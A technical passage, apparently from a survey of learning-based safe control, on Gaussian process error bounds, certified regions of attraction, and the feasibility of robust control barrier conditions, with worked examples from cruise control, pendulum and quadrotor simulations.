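where the length scale ℓ determines how far apart two states must be for their residuals to be nearly uncorrelated. Collect the measurements in a vector y, the kernel values between the data points in a matrix K, and the kernel values between x and the data points in a vector k(x). If the noise has variance ρ², conditioning on the data gives the posterior mean and variance

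μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = h(x) · y, with weights h(x) = (K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x). The variance starts at k(x, x), and data can only reduce it.

Suppose ℓ = 1, ρ = 0.1, and the only measurement is 0.4 at x = 0. There the mean is 0.396 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At x = 0.5 the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.63. At x = 2 the mean is almost zero and the standard deviation is almost 1, about what they would be with no data.

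The confidence tube is the band μ(x) ± βσ(x). An engineer can add μ to the learned model f̂ and use ε(x) = βσ(x) as the error bound for the corrected model.

The value of σ depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on the measured values y, so it stays the same even if the residual is far more irregular than the kernel implies. Either β or a better kernel has to account for that irregularity.

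### A random function or a fixed one

The tube has two interpretations, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analyze both in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. In the Bayesian interpretation, the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Given the data, e(x) is then normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the tube's probability is taken over all the functions that could have produced these data.

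The frequentist analysis treats the true function as fixed and only the noise as random. It assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and has RKHS norm at most B. The RKHS consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, Σ_i α_i k(x, z_i), and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ_{i,j} α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j).

The norm measures irregularity relative to the kernel. With ℓ = 1, a function that rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 2 can have a norm as low as 1.4, but one that makes the same rise over a distance of 0.2 has a norm of at least 7.1.

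Neither assumption implies the other. A random draw from a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel almost surely has an infinite norm, so no finite bound B holds for it. The frequentist assumption is more natural for a certificate about one particular robot, since the robot's dynamics are fixed. However, it requires a value for B, which *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) describes as rarely available in practice.

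### One state or all states at once

With β = 2, the Bayesian tube contains the true value at any single state with probability 95.4%. A certificate requires the tube to contain the true function at every state simultaneously. If the region has 20 places where the posterior errors are nearly independent, the tube contains the true values at all 20 with probability 39%, and for 100 such places the probability is below 1%.

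Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) derived a Bayesian bound that holds at all states. The idea, which Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) reuse in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, is to place a grid of M points over the region. At each grid point, a normally distributed error exceeds βσ with probability at most e^(−β²/2). By the union bound, the tube therefore covers all M points with probability at least 1 − δ if

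β = √(2 ln(M/δ)).

Between grid points, the bound adds an allowance for how much the true function, the mean and the standard deviation can change over the distance to the nearest grid point. This allowance requires a Lipschitz constant of the true function, but under the Bayesian assumption we can derive one from the kernel, with a separate probability that the constant fails to hold.

The grid is used only in the proof and requires no measurements at its points, so M can be very large and the allowance very small. For δ = 0.05, a million grid points give β = 5.8, and 10¹⁸ points (a thousand per axis in six dimensions) give β = 9.4. M grows exponentially with the dimension, but β depends on M only through log M. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise of known variance.

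### How large β has to be

For a fixed function, Srinivas and colleagues gave the first formula for β. Castañeda and colleagues use it for the errors in V̇ and ḣ, in the form

β² = 2B² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ),

where N is the number of measurements, δ is again a failure probability, and the noise has mean zero and a known maximum size. The formula also contains the maximum information gain κ. The information gain of a set of measurements is ½ ln det(I + K/ρ²), which is large if the measurements are precise and far apart, and κ is its largest value over all ways of placing N + 1 measurements in the region.

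Castañeda and colleagues' simulated cruise controller used 189 data points and δ = 0.05. With κ = 1, the cubed logarithm is 560, and β is at least 410 for any B. Engineers often set β near 2. At a state measured repeatedly, σ falls as the inverse square root of the number of measurements, so a tube with β = 410 would need about 42,000 times as many measurements there to be as narrow as one with β = 2. Even κ = 1 is optimistic, because a single measurement already has an information gain of 2.3 if k(x, x) = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

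Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed most of this excess. In units where ρ = 1, and with κ now covering one measurement fewer than the data set contains, their formula is

β = B + R√(2(κ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This includes Gaussian noise and any bounded zero-mean noise. The noise only has to be sub-Gaussian given everything that happened before, so a learning controller may choose each new measurement based on earlier ones. With κ = 1, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is B + 3.2.

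The maximum information gain is hard to compute and covers data sets that the engineer never collected. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) replaced it with a determinant computed from the actual data. For ρ ≤ 1,

β = B + (R/ρ)√(ln det(I + K/ρ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

With 189 measurements and R = ρ = 0.1, this gives B + 4.0 if all measurements are at the same state, B + 30 if they are so far apart that the kernel treats them as uncorrelated, and a value in between for any other arrangement. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that results in Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier doctoral thesis imply the same bound for ρ ≤ 1 and a slightly smaller one for ρ > 1, though few researchers had used them.

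### Separating noise from missing data

These formulas multiply σ by a single number, although the prediction error has two sources. If w_i is the noise in measurement i, the error splits into

e(x) − μ(x) = [e(x) − Σ h_i e(x_i)] − Σ h_i w_i.

The bracket is the error that would remain without measurement noise. It is at most Bσ̃(x) for every function with norm up to B, where σ̃² = σ² − ρ²‖h‖². The last sum is the effect of the noise, which is small far from the data because the weights h_i are close to zero there.

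Older proofs use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the noise from the weights. This makes the noise term proportional to σ, so it is largest far from the data, where noise has almost no effect. Teutsch and colleagues instead bound the sum Σ h_i w_i directly at the points of a grid. For independent sub-Gaussian noise and a fixed data set, half the width of their tube is

Bσ̃(x) + R‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(4M/δ)) + Δ,

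where Δ is the allowance for states between grid points.

The next table shows several tubes for 189 measurements at a single state, with ℓ = 1, B = 5, R = ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and noise between −0.1 and 0.1. For the last row, the states form an interval of length 10 and the grid is fine enough that Δ = 0.001.

| Tube | Half-width at the measured state | Half-width far from it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.015 | 2 |
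| Early formula | at least 6.6 | at least 910 |
| Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe | 0.065 | 9.0 |
| Teutsch and colleagues | 0.050 | 5.0 |

A function with norm 5 can have the value 5 far from the data, so a valid tube must be at least as wide there as the one in the last row, and the tube with β = 2 is too narrow. At the measured state, almost all the error comes from noise, and two standard deviations are about right for that state alone.

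Teutsch and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of data collection for each setting. Their bound gave a smaller total tube width than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every case, and the advantage grew from one to three input dimensions. With few data, another bound from Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe's paper gave a width up to 7.5% smaller than Teutsch and colleagues' bound, but it contains a factor that grows with √N and soon became wider than theirs.

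They also used the tubes to control a simulated scalar system with the unknown residual exp(−x²) sin(10x). Their tube allowed the controller to satisfy the robust constraint at more states than Abbasi-Yadkori's did. However, they set B = 1, which is too small. The residual is about 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157. Under their kernel, which has a length scale of 0.07, these two states are practically uncorrelated, so the residual's norm is at least 1.4. The experiment compares the widths of the tubes, but the guarantee therefore does not apply to it.

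The new bound also covers correlated noise, which is common in dynamics data. When an engineer computes derivatives from successive position readings, each reading enters two derivative estimates, so their errors are correlated. For noise with known variance but arbitrary tails, the bound grows with √M instead of √(ln M). On the table's grid, this would raise the factor multiplying R‖h‖ from 6.8 to about 65,000.

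The proofs assume that the measured states are fixed in advance. This assumption fails for a controller that updates its model as it runs, because earlier noise partly determines which state it chooses next. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound allows for this dependence.

### Bounded noise without probabilities

If each w_i lies between −ν and ν, a bound can hold with certainty at every state, for any distribution of the noise within these limits. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2021) and Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) give such bounds in closed form, treating the interpolation error and the noise separately. The noise contributes at most ν Σ |h_i|. For the 189 repeated measurements this is 0.1, the same as for a single measurement, because in the worst case the errors do not average out. Reed and colleagues also derive a probabilistic bound that holds only at one state at a time.

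Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, compute the smallest bound that the assumptions allow. They look for the largest value at x of any function that has norm at most B and agrees with all the measurements for some permitted noise. Duality turns this into a familiar formula. For one output, give each measurement its own assumed noise variance ρ_i², and let D be the diagonal matrix of these variances, which replaces ρ²I in μ and σ. Then the tube μ ± βσ is valid with

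β² = B² + Σ ν²/ρ_i² − yᵀ(K + D)⁻¹y.

The numbers ρ_i are now free parameters and no longer describe the noise. Every positive choice gives a valid tube, and the best choice at each state gives the optimal bound. A controller can therefore stop the optimization early without losing the guarantee.

The optimal bound can be much smaller than ν. If the 189 measurement errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest and smallest measurements together determine the true value to within about 0.001. If all the errors equal 0.1, the measurements agree with each other, but the bound must remain close to 0.1 because a sensor with a constant offset would produce the same data. The probabilistic formulas rule out such an offset by assuming that the noise has mean zero.

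Lahr and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated planar quadrotor with wind disturbing its acceleration measurements. They scored each bound on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the bound without any data. With 1,000 measurements, solving the full problem took about 300 seconds on average. A hundred steps of gradient descent on the parameters ρ_i took 5 seconds and scored 0.15. Reed and colleagues' formula took 0.05 seconds and scored 0.71. With 100 measurements, the formula's score averaged 0.70 but reached 2.09 at the worst state, where ignoring the data would have given a smaller bound. The formula scored worse than gradient descent partly because it can use only one noise limit for all directions, while the simulated wind was eight times stronger horizontally than vertically.

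### Certifying and enlarging a region of attraction

Berkenkamp and colleagues used these tubes in a reinforcement learning method that improves a controller while keeping the system within a certified region of attraction. They model the error of their prior model with a Gaussian process and assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ(x, u) of the predicted state μ(x, u) for all states and inputs and after every update. With ε = βσ, the discrete-time robust condition is V(μ(x, u)) + L_Vβσ(x, u) < V(x), where the left-hand side is an upper bound on the next value of V.

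They check this condition on a grid in which every state lies within τ of a grid point. Let the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f and the controller L_π. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes the next value of V by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ and the current value by at most L_Vτ. At each grid point the condition is therefore

V(μ(x, u)) + L_Vβσ(x, u) < V(x) − Lτ, with L = L_V L_f(1 + L_π) + L_V.

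If every grid point with V(x) ≤ c satisfies the condition, the set V(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction of the true system with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition fails near the equilibrium, where V(x) is smaller than Lτ. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an initial controller already stabilizes a small set around the equilibrium.

The computer evaluates the model at these grid points, but the system never has to visit them, whereas it must visit the samples used in a Lipschitz bound. The grid still becomes impractical in higher dimensions. On a region with sides of length 2, τ = 0.001 requires 4 million points for two states and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. The computation does not have to run in real time, because a controller that has passed the test remains safe to use in its certified region while the computer works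 on the next one.

Learning then proceeds in rounds:

1. The algorithm adjusts the controller to reduce its predicted cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
2. It finds the largest c for which all the grid points pass.
3. Among states in this region, it considers every input for which even the upper limit on the next value of V is at most c. It selects the state and input with the widest confidence interval.
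4. The current controller drives the system toward that state, the system applies the selected input once, and the algorithm adds the measurement to the data.

The exploratory input may violate the decrease condition, but it is safe because the next state still lies in the certified region, from which the current controller can bring the system back. As σ shrinks, more grid points satisfy the decrease condition and the region can grow.

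For an idealized version of the algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that three statements hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction, exploration never leaves the true region, and after finitely many measurements the algorithm has explored at least as much as a baseline given the next value of V to within a chosen accuracy. The number of measurements required grows with the number of state–input pairs on the grid and with the inverse square of the accuracy. The proof uses β = B + 4R√(κ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), whose noise term is up to 2.8 times as large as that of Chowdhury and Gopalan.

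The experiment is a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, which falls if it tilts too far. The prior model is linear, has too small a mass and omits friction, so the controller designed for it pushes too weakly and has a small region of attraction. The learned controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and V is the controller's estimated future cost. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The controller also performed far better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

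Unlike the theory, the practical algorithm approximates the search for the best controller by gradient descent, which loses the exploration guarantee but not safety. It also fixes β at 2 because the theoretical value would have required more data. As Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, not at all states jointly. The theorem's guarantee is joint, so it does not cover the published run. The run's success is evidence that β = 2 was adequate for this pendulum and kernel.

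### Later methods

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach from one-step predictions to whole trajectories. Its controller computes a region that contains the state at each future step with high probability, and keeps these regions within the safety constraints. The last region must lie in a set already known to be safe, so a safe plan also exists at every later step. The paper uses the method to explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum and to learn a task on a cart-pole.

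*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) uses the Gaussian process's standard deviation to decide when to collect more data. The method learns both the drift and the input effect and assumes a known norm bound for each component of the dynamics.

Exact Gaussian process regression requires storing and inverting a matrix that grows with the number of measurements. To reduce this computation, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the kernel with a fixed number of trigonometric functions, for use in model predictive control. Its uniform bound still requires B and has the same form as the bound for an exact Gaussian process, plus two terms for the part of the true function that the trigonometric functions cannot represent.

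### Barrier conditions in real time

If the Gaussian process models the error in ḣ directly, the robust barrier condition is

ḣ (model) + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −γ(h).

Castañeda and colleagues choose a kernel that preserves the linear dependence of the error on u. The standard deviation is then the norm of a linear function of u, and the controller solves a second-order cone program, which may have no solution. In *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024), Aali and Liu extend this to constraints such as a position limit, where the input affects only a higher derivative of h. They prove that if the functions that play the role of γ are linear, the model error remains a separate additive term, which a single Gaussian process can learn.

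These controllers use data collected before the run. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, update the model during the run while keeping the number of data points fixed. Of their 100 points, 50 are near the current state and 50 cover the rest of the region. When a new measurement arrives, the candidates for deletion are the 50 distant points and the nearby point with the least weight in the current prediction. The algorithm deletes the candidate most strongly correlated with the rest of the data.

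Gutierrez and Hoagg update the previous inverse matrix after each change, which takes on the order of p² operations, while recomputing it would take on the order of p³. For p = 100, updating takes about 100 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. Their simulated controllers chose a new input 1,000 times per second, but they report no computing times. For comparison, Castañeda and colleagues' cone program with 189 data points took 7.4 milliseconds per step on a laptop, or about 135 steps per second.

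Deleting data limits the choice of error bound. Lahr and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic bounds apply only to data sets that grow. Gutierrez and Hoagg use a deterministic bound for noise of known maximum size, with

β² = B² + p − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y,

which is the formula of Lahr and colleagues with every ρ_i equal to the noise limit. Because each old and new tube is valid, the controller can blend smoothly from one to the next after an update, and the blended tube is valid too.

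In the pendulum example, B is 100 and the prior standard deviation is 10, so without data the tube has a half-width of 1,005 rad/s², about 15 times the largest acceleration due to gravity. Fifty recent measurements at nearly the same state reduce σ to about 0.14 and the half-width to about 14 rad/s². The pendulum stayed within its angle limit with either tube, but with the initial tube it could not follow the desired motion near the limit. In a second simulation, a wheeled robot moved among obstacles on a slope. With the initial tube, the safety filter permanently overrode the desired input. With the updated tube, the robot reached its goals. Both simulations assume that the input effect is known exactly and place no limit on the safety filter's input.

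## When no control input satisfies the condition for every model

A robust condition protects a system only if, at every state the system reaches, some control input satisfies the condition. This property, called feasibility, can fail even when every candidate model is easy to control. Suppose ẋ = gu, where the gain g is known only to be either +1 or −1. With V = x²/2, the certificate requires V̇ = xgu < 0. At x = 1, u must be negative if g = +1 and positive if g = −1, so no input works for both models.

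The example separates two statements that sound alike:

- For every model, there is an input that satisfies the condition.
- There is an input that satisfies the condition for every model.

In the example, each model has an input that satisfies the condition, but the input differs between models. The robust condition requires a single input that works for every model, because the controller has to choose u without knowing g.

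A controller that stores its past inputs can learn the sign. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, applies this idea to a discrete-time double integrator, a system whose input sets its acceleration. No linear feedback stabilizes it for both signs of the input. Rantzer's controller checks whether past inputs have, on balance, moved the state in the direction expected if the sign is positive. If so, it applies the feedback −Kx, and otherwise it applies Kx. The function that replaces V depends on the recorded data as well as the state, so it can decrease as the controller learns, even while the controller is using the wrong sign.

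If Rantzer's system starts at rest with an output of 1 and no disturbance acts on it, not knowing the sign raises the guaranteed limit on the total cost from about 6 to 75. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) describes the approach as suitable when one controller must serve several systems that share no Lyapunov function. A few wrong inputs do little harm to stability because the controller can correct them later, but at the edge of a safe set, one wrong input may be enough to take the system outside it.

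### Uncontrollable candidates in a convex set

Most error bounds in this field produce convex sets, such as balls, boxes and ellipsoids. The smallest convex set that contains the gains −1 and +1 is the interval [−1, 1]. This interval includes g = 0, for which the input has no effect, so the set now contains a model with no suitable input.

The same thing happens in general. At a given state, let a be the value of ḣ + γ(h) with zero input, and let b be the change in ḣ per unit of input. The barrier condition is then a + bu ≥ 0. If the candidate pairs (a, b) form a closed, bounded, convex set and the permitted inputs are also convex, a standard minimax theorem gives

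sup over u of min over (a, b) of (a + bu) = min over (a, b) of sup over u of (a + bu).

If the left-hand side is negative at a state, no input satisfies the robust condition there. The right-hand side is then negative too, so the set contains at least one candidate that no input can make safe and that the data have not yet ruled out. Engineers usually assume that h is a valid barrier function for the true system, but that assumption does not remove such candidates from an ellipsoidal or box-shaped set.

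### When braking harder stops helping

Suppose a is known and b lies within ε_g of a positive estimate b̂. For a positive input, the robust condition is

a + (b̂ − ε_g)u ≥ 0.

Each additional unit of input raises the worst-case value by b̂ − ε_g. If u is the braking effort of a car, braking harder helps only while ε_g is below b̂. With a = −2 and b̂ = 1, the smallest sufficient input is 2 when ε_g = 0, 4 when ε_g = 0.5, and 40 when ε_g = 0.95. At ε_g = 1, no input is sufficient, because the brakes might do nothing. If the brakes cannot deliver an input above 5, no available input satisfies the condition once ε_g exceeds 0.6.

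An uncertain drift alone creates no such threshold, because its error does not grow with the input.

### Feasibility of the Gaussian process controller

The 2021 paper by Castañeda and colleagues works out exactly when an input exists if the error bound comes from Gaussian process regression. Their kernel for the errors in V̇ and ḣ, which keeps the predicted error linear in u, is

k₀(x, x′) + Σ_j u_j k_j(x, x′) u′_j.

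This amounts to one Gaussian process for the drift's contribution to the error and one for each input's contribution. At a given state, the variance of the error is then quadratic in u.

Write â and b̂ for the estimates of a and b after the Gaussian process has corrected the model, and C for the covariance matrix of (a, b). With several inputs, b is a vector. The robust barrier condition becomes

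β√((1, u)ᵀ C (1, u)) ≤ â + b̂ · u,

where β is the number of standard deviations in the confidence tube. In their second-order cone program, only the Lyapunov condition has slack, so the barrier condition alone decides whether there is a solution. A quadratic program with one linear constraint is feasible whenever the input has any effect on it, but a cone program can be infeasible with a single constraint.

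Castañeda and colleagues first give a necessary condition,

(â, b̂) C⁻¹ (â, b̂)ᵀ ≥ β².

The estimates must lie at least β standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation depends on the direction. If they were closer, the ellipsoid of candidates would contain (0, 0) in its interior, along with candidates for which the input has no effect and h falls too fast.

Their sufficient condition involves only the gain. With one input, β times the standard deviation of b must be less than |b̂|, the same comparison as between ε_g and b̂. With several inputs, let C_b be the part of C for b. The matrix β²C_b − b̂b̂ᵀ must have a negative eigenvalue, so in at least one direction the estimated effect of the input exceeds β standard deviations. A car with well-understood brakes can therefore satisfy the condition even if the effect of its steering is very uncertain. The corresponding eigenvector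 gives the direction of a safe input.

The full theorem combines the necessary condition with three cases, according to the sign of the smallest eigenvalue:

- If it is negative, the program is feasible, and arbitrarily large inputs in the right direction satisfy the constraint.
- If it is positive, the safe inputs form a bounded set, which may be empty. The theorem tests the input that minimizes the difference between the squares of the constraint's two sides. The program is feasible if â + b̂ · u is non-negative there.
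- If it is zero, the program is feasible if â + b̂ · u is positive at the input with the smallest uncertainty.

The next table shows the cases for one input with b̂ = 1. The errors in a and b are uncorrelated, and β times the standard deviation of a is 1.

| β × standard deviation of b | Safe inputs if â = 2 | Safe inputs if â = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.90 and above | 4.43 and above |
| 1.0 | −0.75 and above | none |
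| 1.5 | −0.63 to 3.83 | none |

If â = 2, the system satisfies the condition without any input, even when the gain estimate is poor. If â = −2, the controller has to act, and it can do so safely only if the gain estimate is accurate enough. The bottom right entry also satisfies the necessary condition but has no solution, so the necessary condition does not guarantee one.

All these results assume an unlimited input. The proof of the sufficient condition takes an input "large enough", and the required size grows without bound as β times the standard deviation approaches |b̂|. In the table's upper right entry, an actuator limited to 4 would fail even though the sufficient condition holds. The assumption also conflicts with the error bound, because the formula for β applies only to a bounded set of inputs. Enlarging that set to allow larger inputs can increase the maximum information gain and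 therefore β.

The allowed uncertainty in the gain depends strongly on β. With β = 2, the standard deviation of the gain may be up to half the gain's estimated size. The early formula gives a β of at least 410 for this paper's data set, which requires the standard deviation to be below 0.25% of the estimated size.

### The cruise-control test

Castañeda and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s behind another car driving at 14 m/s. The barrier function is h = z − 1.8v, where z is the distance to the car ahead and v is the speed, so the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. The model used a mass of 1,650 kg, but the true mass was 3,300 kg.

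They also doubled the rolling resistance, so resistance divided by mass stays the same. The model's drift is therefore exact, and its only error is that the wheel force has half the predicted effect. For example, at 20 m/s on the safety boundary, the brakes must supply a deceleration of 3.2 m/s² to keep h from falling. This takes about 10,600 newtons, but a controller that relies on the model applies only 5,300.

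With the uncorrected model, the car violated the safe distance after about 7 seconds. Castañeda and colleagues used the data from this run to fit the first Gaussian process, then ran the cone program. They stopped each run when the program became infeasible and added the new data. The program always became infeasible before the car became unsafe. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the program stayed feasible for the whole run. The car stayed at a safe distance and behaved almost as it did with a controller that knew the true dynamics.

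The test supports the feasibility analysis, since the feasible region grew as data accumulated. It does not show how to learn safely on a real road, because the first data came from a run that violated the safety constraint, and in the next episodes the simulation ended when the controller found no feasible input.

Aali and Liu derive similar feasibility conditions for constraints such as position limits. In their cruise-control test, the model had a quarter of the true mass and overestimated the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s. After 119 samples, the controller kept the required distance of 30 meters. In a second test, on an active car suspension, 174 samples were enough to keep the car body's vertical displacement within 6 cm.

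However, their sufficient condition requires the counterpart of β²C_b − b̂b̂ᵀ to be negative definite. This is impossible with two or more inputs, because some direction is then perpendicular to b̂, and the matrix's quadratic form is positive along it. A single negative eigenvalue is enough, as in the original result.

### Learning the drift and the input effect together

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, learn the full matrix [f g] instead of the error in ḣ, so the same model works for any choice of V or h. This is difficult because there are many correlations between the matrix's entries. With six states and two inputs, [f g] has 18 entries, and a general covariance matrix for them has 324 entries.

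Their matrix-variate Gaussian process builds this covariance from a 6 by 6 matrix for the rows and a 3 by 3 matrix for the columns, with 45 entries in total. With k data points, it inverts a k by k matrix instead of a 6k by 6k one, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 200. In a pendulum simulation, it was much faster than the general model and about as accurate. The model requires the measurement noise to have the same correlations between states as the dynamics, up to a constant factor.

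The resulting controller again solves a cone program, and Dhiman and colleagues restrict its inputs to a convex set. In the simplest case, the tube's β is the normal quantile, about 2.3 for 99% probability, so the program is feasible with far less data than under a bound for a fixed function. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it treats the dynamics as random and applies to one moment at a time.

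Dhiman and colleagues also account for the time between control updates. They require a + bu ≥ ζ instead of a + bu ≥ 0, and use a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to calculate how long the original condition then holds with the input fixed. A larger ζ allows longer intervals but makes the program infeasible at more states. In their vehicle simulation, the theoretical Lipschitz constant was a few orders of magnitude larger than a numerical estimate, so the guaranteed intervals were correspondingly short.

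Dhiman and colleagues do not prove that their optimization problem has a solution. If it has none, they suggest that the controller ask a human to take over or to provide more training data.

### Testing the brakes before they are needed

Data from normal operation may contain little information about the inputs needed for safety. For example, a car accelerating toward its target speed collects data on how it responds to the accelerator, but the uncertainty about braking remains large. The barrier condition is easy to satisfy while the car ahead is far away, so this uncertainty can go unnoticed until the car needs to brake and the program becomes infeasible.

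In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe a controller that monitors the smallest eigenvalue of β²C_b − b̂b̂ᵀ as it runs. When this eigenvalue rises to a threshold just below zero, the controller applies an input in the safe direction given by the corresponding eigenvector, measures the response and adds it to the data. In one simulation, a car began without data, at 20 m/s and 100 meters behind the car ahead. The controller tested the brakes while the car still had room, and the measurements expanded the region where the sufficient condition held.

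The system provably stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the program remains feasible throughout the run, a property called recursive feasibility. The proof assumes that a safe direction is available at the start, that the input always affects ḣ, and that the estimated effect never becomes exactly zero. It also assumes that no new measurement makes the updated gain estimate perpendicular to the direction just tested.

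The proof again relies on unlimited inputs. If the drift is known and the measurement noise has standard deviation ρ, one measurement with input u reduces the uncertainty in the gain to about ρ/|u|, so a single measurement with a large enough input determines the gain as precisely as necessary. A controller with limited inputs may need many measurements, and it has to collect them before the system reaches the boundary.

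### Exploring after the program becomes infeasible

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, allow the robust condition to be infeasible at the start and restrict the inputs to a bounded set. While the cone program has a solution, the controller applies it. When it has none, the controller applies the permitted input with the largest value of

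predicted ḣ + L_h βσ(x, u),

where L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h and σ combines the standard deviations of all components of the dynamics. The robust condition subtracts the same margin. The exploratory input is thus the one that would be safest if the uncertainty turned out as favorably as possible. It may violate the barrier condition, but the method limits how long this can continue.

Capone and colleagues make five assumptions:

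1. The speed ‖ẋ‖ has a known upper limit.
2. The safe set is bounded, and h has a known Lipschitz constant.
3. At every state, some permitted input satisfies the true barrier condition with a slack of at least η > 0.
4. The measurement noise is independent and Gaussian.
5. Each component of the residual has a known RKHS norm bound.

The method needs no prior model of the dynamics, but the third assumption still requires considerable knowledge, because the engineer has to choose an h that is valid for the unknown system with its real actuators.

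The proof shows that every exploratory measurement is informative. Since the program is infeasible, the lower limit on ḣ at the chosen input is below −γ(h). By the third assumption, the upper limit at that input is at least −γ(h) + η, because some permitted input achieves this value and the controller has chosen the largest upper limit. The two limits differ by 2L_hβσ, so

2L_h βσ > η.

Each exploratory measurement therefore takes place where σ is larger than η/(2L_hβ). The sum of the variances at these measurements is at most a constant times the maximum information gain. For the squared exponential kernel, this gain grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of measurements, and so does β, so the program must become feasible after a finite number ΔN of exploratory measurements.

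The explicit formula for ΔN in the theorem is unreliable, though, because its proof applies the limit on the summed variances to the summed standard deviations, which can be much larger. We can repair the argument by squaring the inequality above before summing. The required number is still finite but grows roughly as 1/η².

All ΔN measurements have to fit into the time before the system can reach the boundary. If h is 10 and cannot fall faster than 20 per second, the boundary is at least half a second away, so 1,000 measurements must be taken at a rate of one every 0.5 milliseconds. If the program first becomes infeasible at h = 0.01, the interval shrinks to 0.5 microseconds. Capone and colleagues prove that, with fast enough sampling and a starting point strictly inside the safe set, feasibility returns before the system reaches the boundary with probability at least 1 − δ.

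In the cruise control test, the method had no prior model and used ten initial data points only to fit the kernel's parameters. The program was often infeasible at first but became feasible after about 6 seconds, and h stayed positive for the full 100 seconds. In the test on a simulated quadrotor near the ground, the prior model covered only how position depends on velocity and how orientation depends on angular rates. The program became feasible again after 2 seconds. During exploration, the controller alternated between two barrier functions, although the theorem covers only one.

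Both simulations took up to 100,000 measurements per second. The quadrotor's limit on thrust acceleration was 15,000 in units where gravity is 9.81, so its inputs were effectively unbounded. When Capone and colleagues restricted the sampling rate in a further test with 100 starting points, some runs failed. Their exploratory inputs still led to fewer failures than random ones and needed less data.

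### Limited inputs

Input limits affect which states are safe. Suppose a vehicle must stop before a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At 8 m/s, it needs 6.4 meters to stop. If a disturbance can push it forward with up to 1 m/s², it needs 8 meters, and if the brakes may also deliver only 80% of their nominal force, it needs 10.7 meters. In the worst case, no controller can stop a vehicle moving at 8 m/s before the wall if it is less than 10.7 meters away, so the safe set must exclude such states.

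*Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) constructs a restricted set of this kind for second-order systems with an upper and a lower position limit. The two limits can require opposite inputs, so the set must ensure that a single input can satisfy both. The paper proves that the set is invariant under bounded inputs and disturbances if the actuator is strong enough. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a network to approximate the largest safe set under input limits, but assumes that the dynamics are known.

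For linear systems with one input, each robust constraint sets an upper or lower limit on that input, so the safe inputs form an interval. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) calculates this interval exactly, along with a margin that turns negative when no safe input remains. In a simulation of a two-wheeled balancing robot, the filter remained feasible at all 16 corners of the uncertainty set. With a torque limit of 1.18 N·m, the smallest margin was 0.0073 N·m, or 0.6% of the limit. In a harder test on the nonlinear equations, the filter lost feasibility when the model error went beyond the certified set. The paper leaves a proof of recursive feasibility to future work.

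Another approach keeps the uncertain gain out of the safety filter. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter computes a safe command for a known reference model, and an adaptive controller makes the real system follow that model despite uncertain actuators. The filter doesn't have to find one motor input that works for every gain, but safety depends on how closely the real system tracks the reference.

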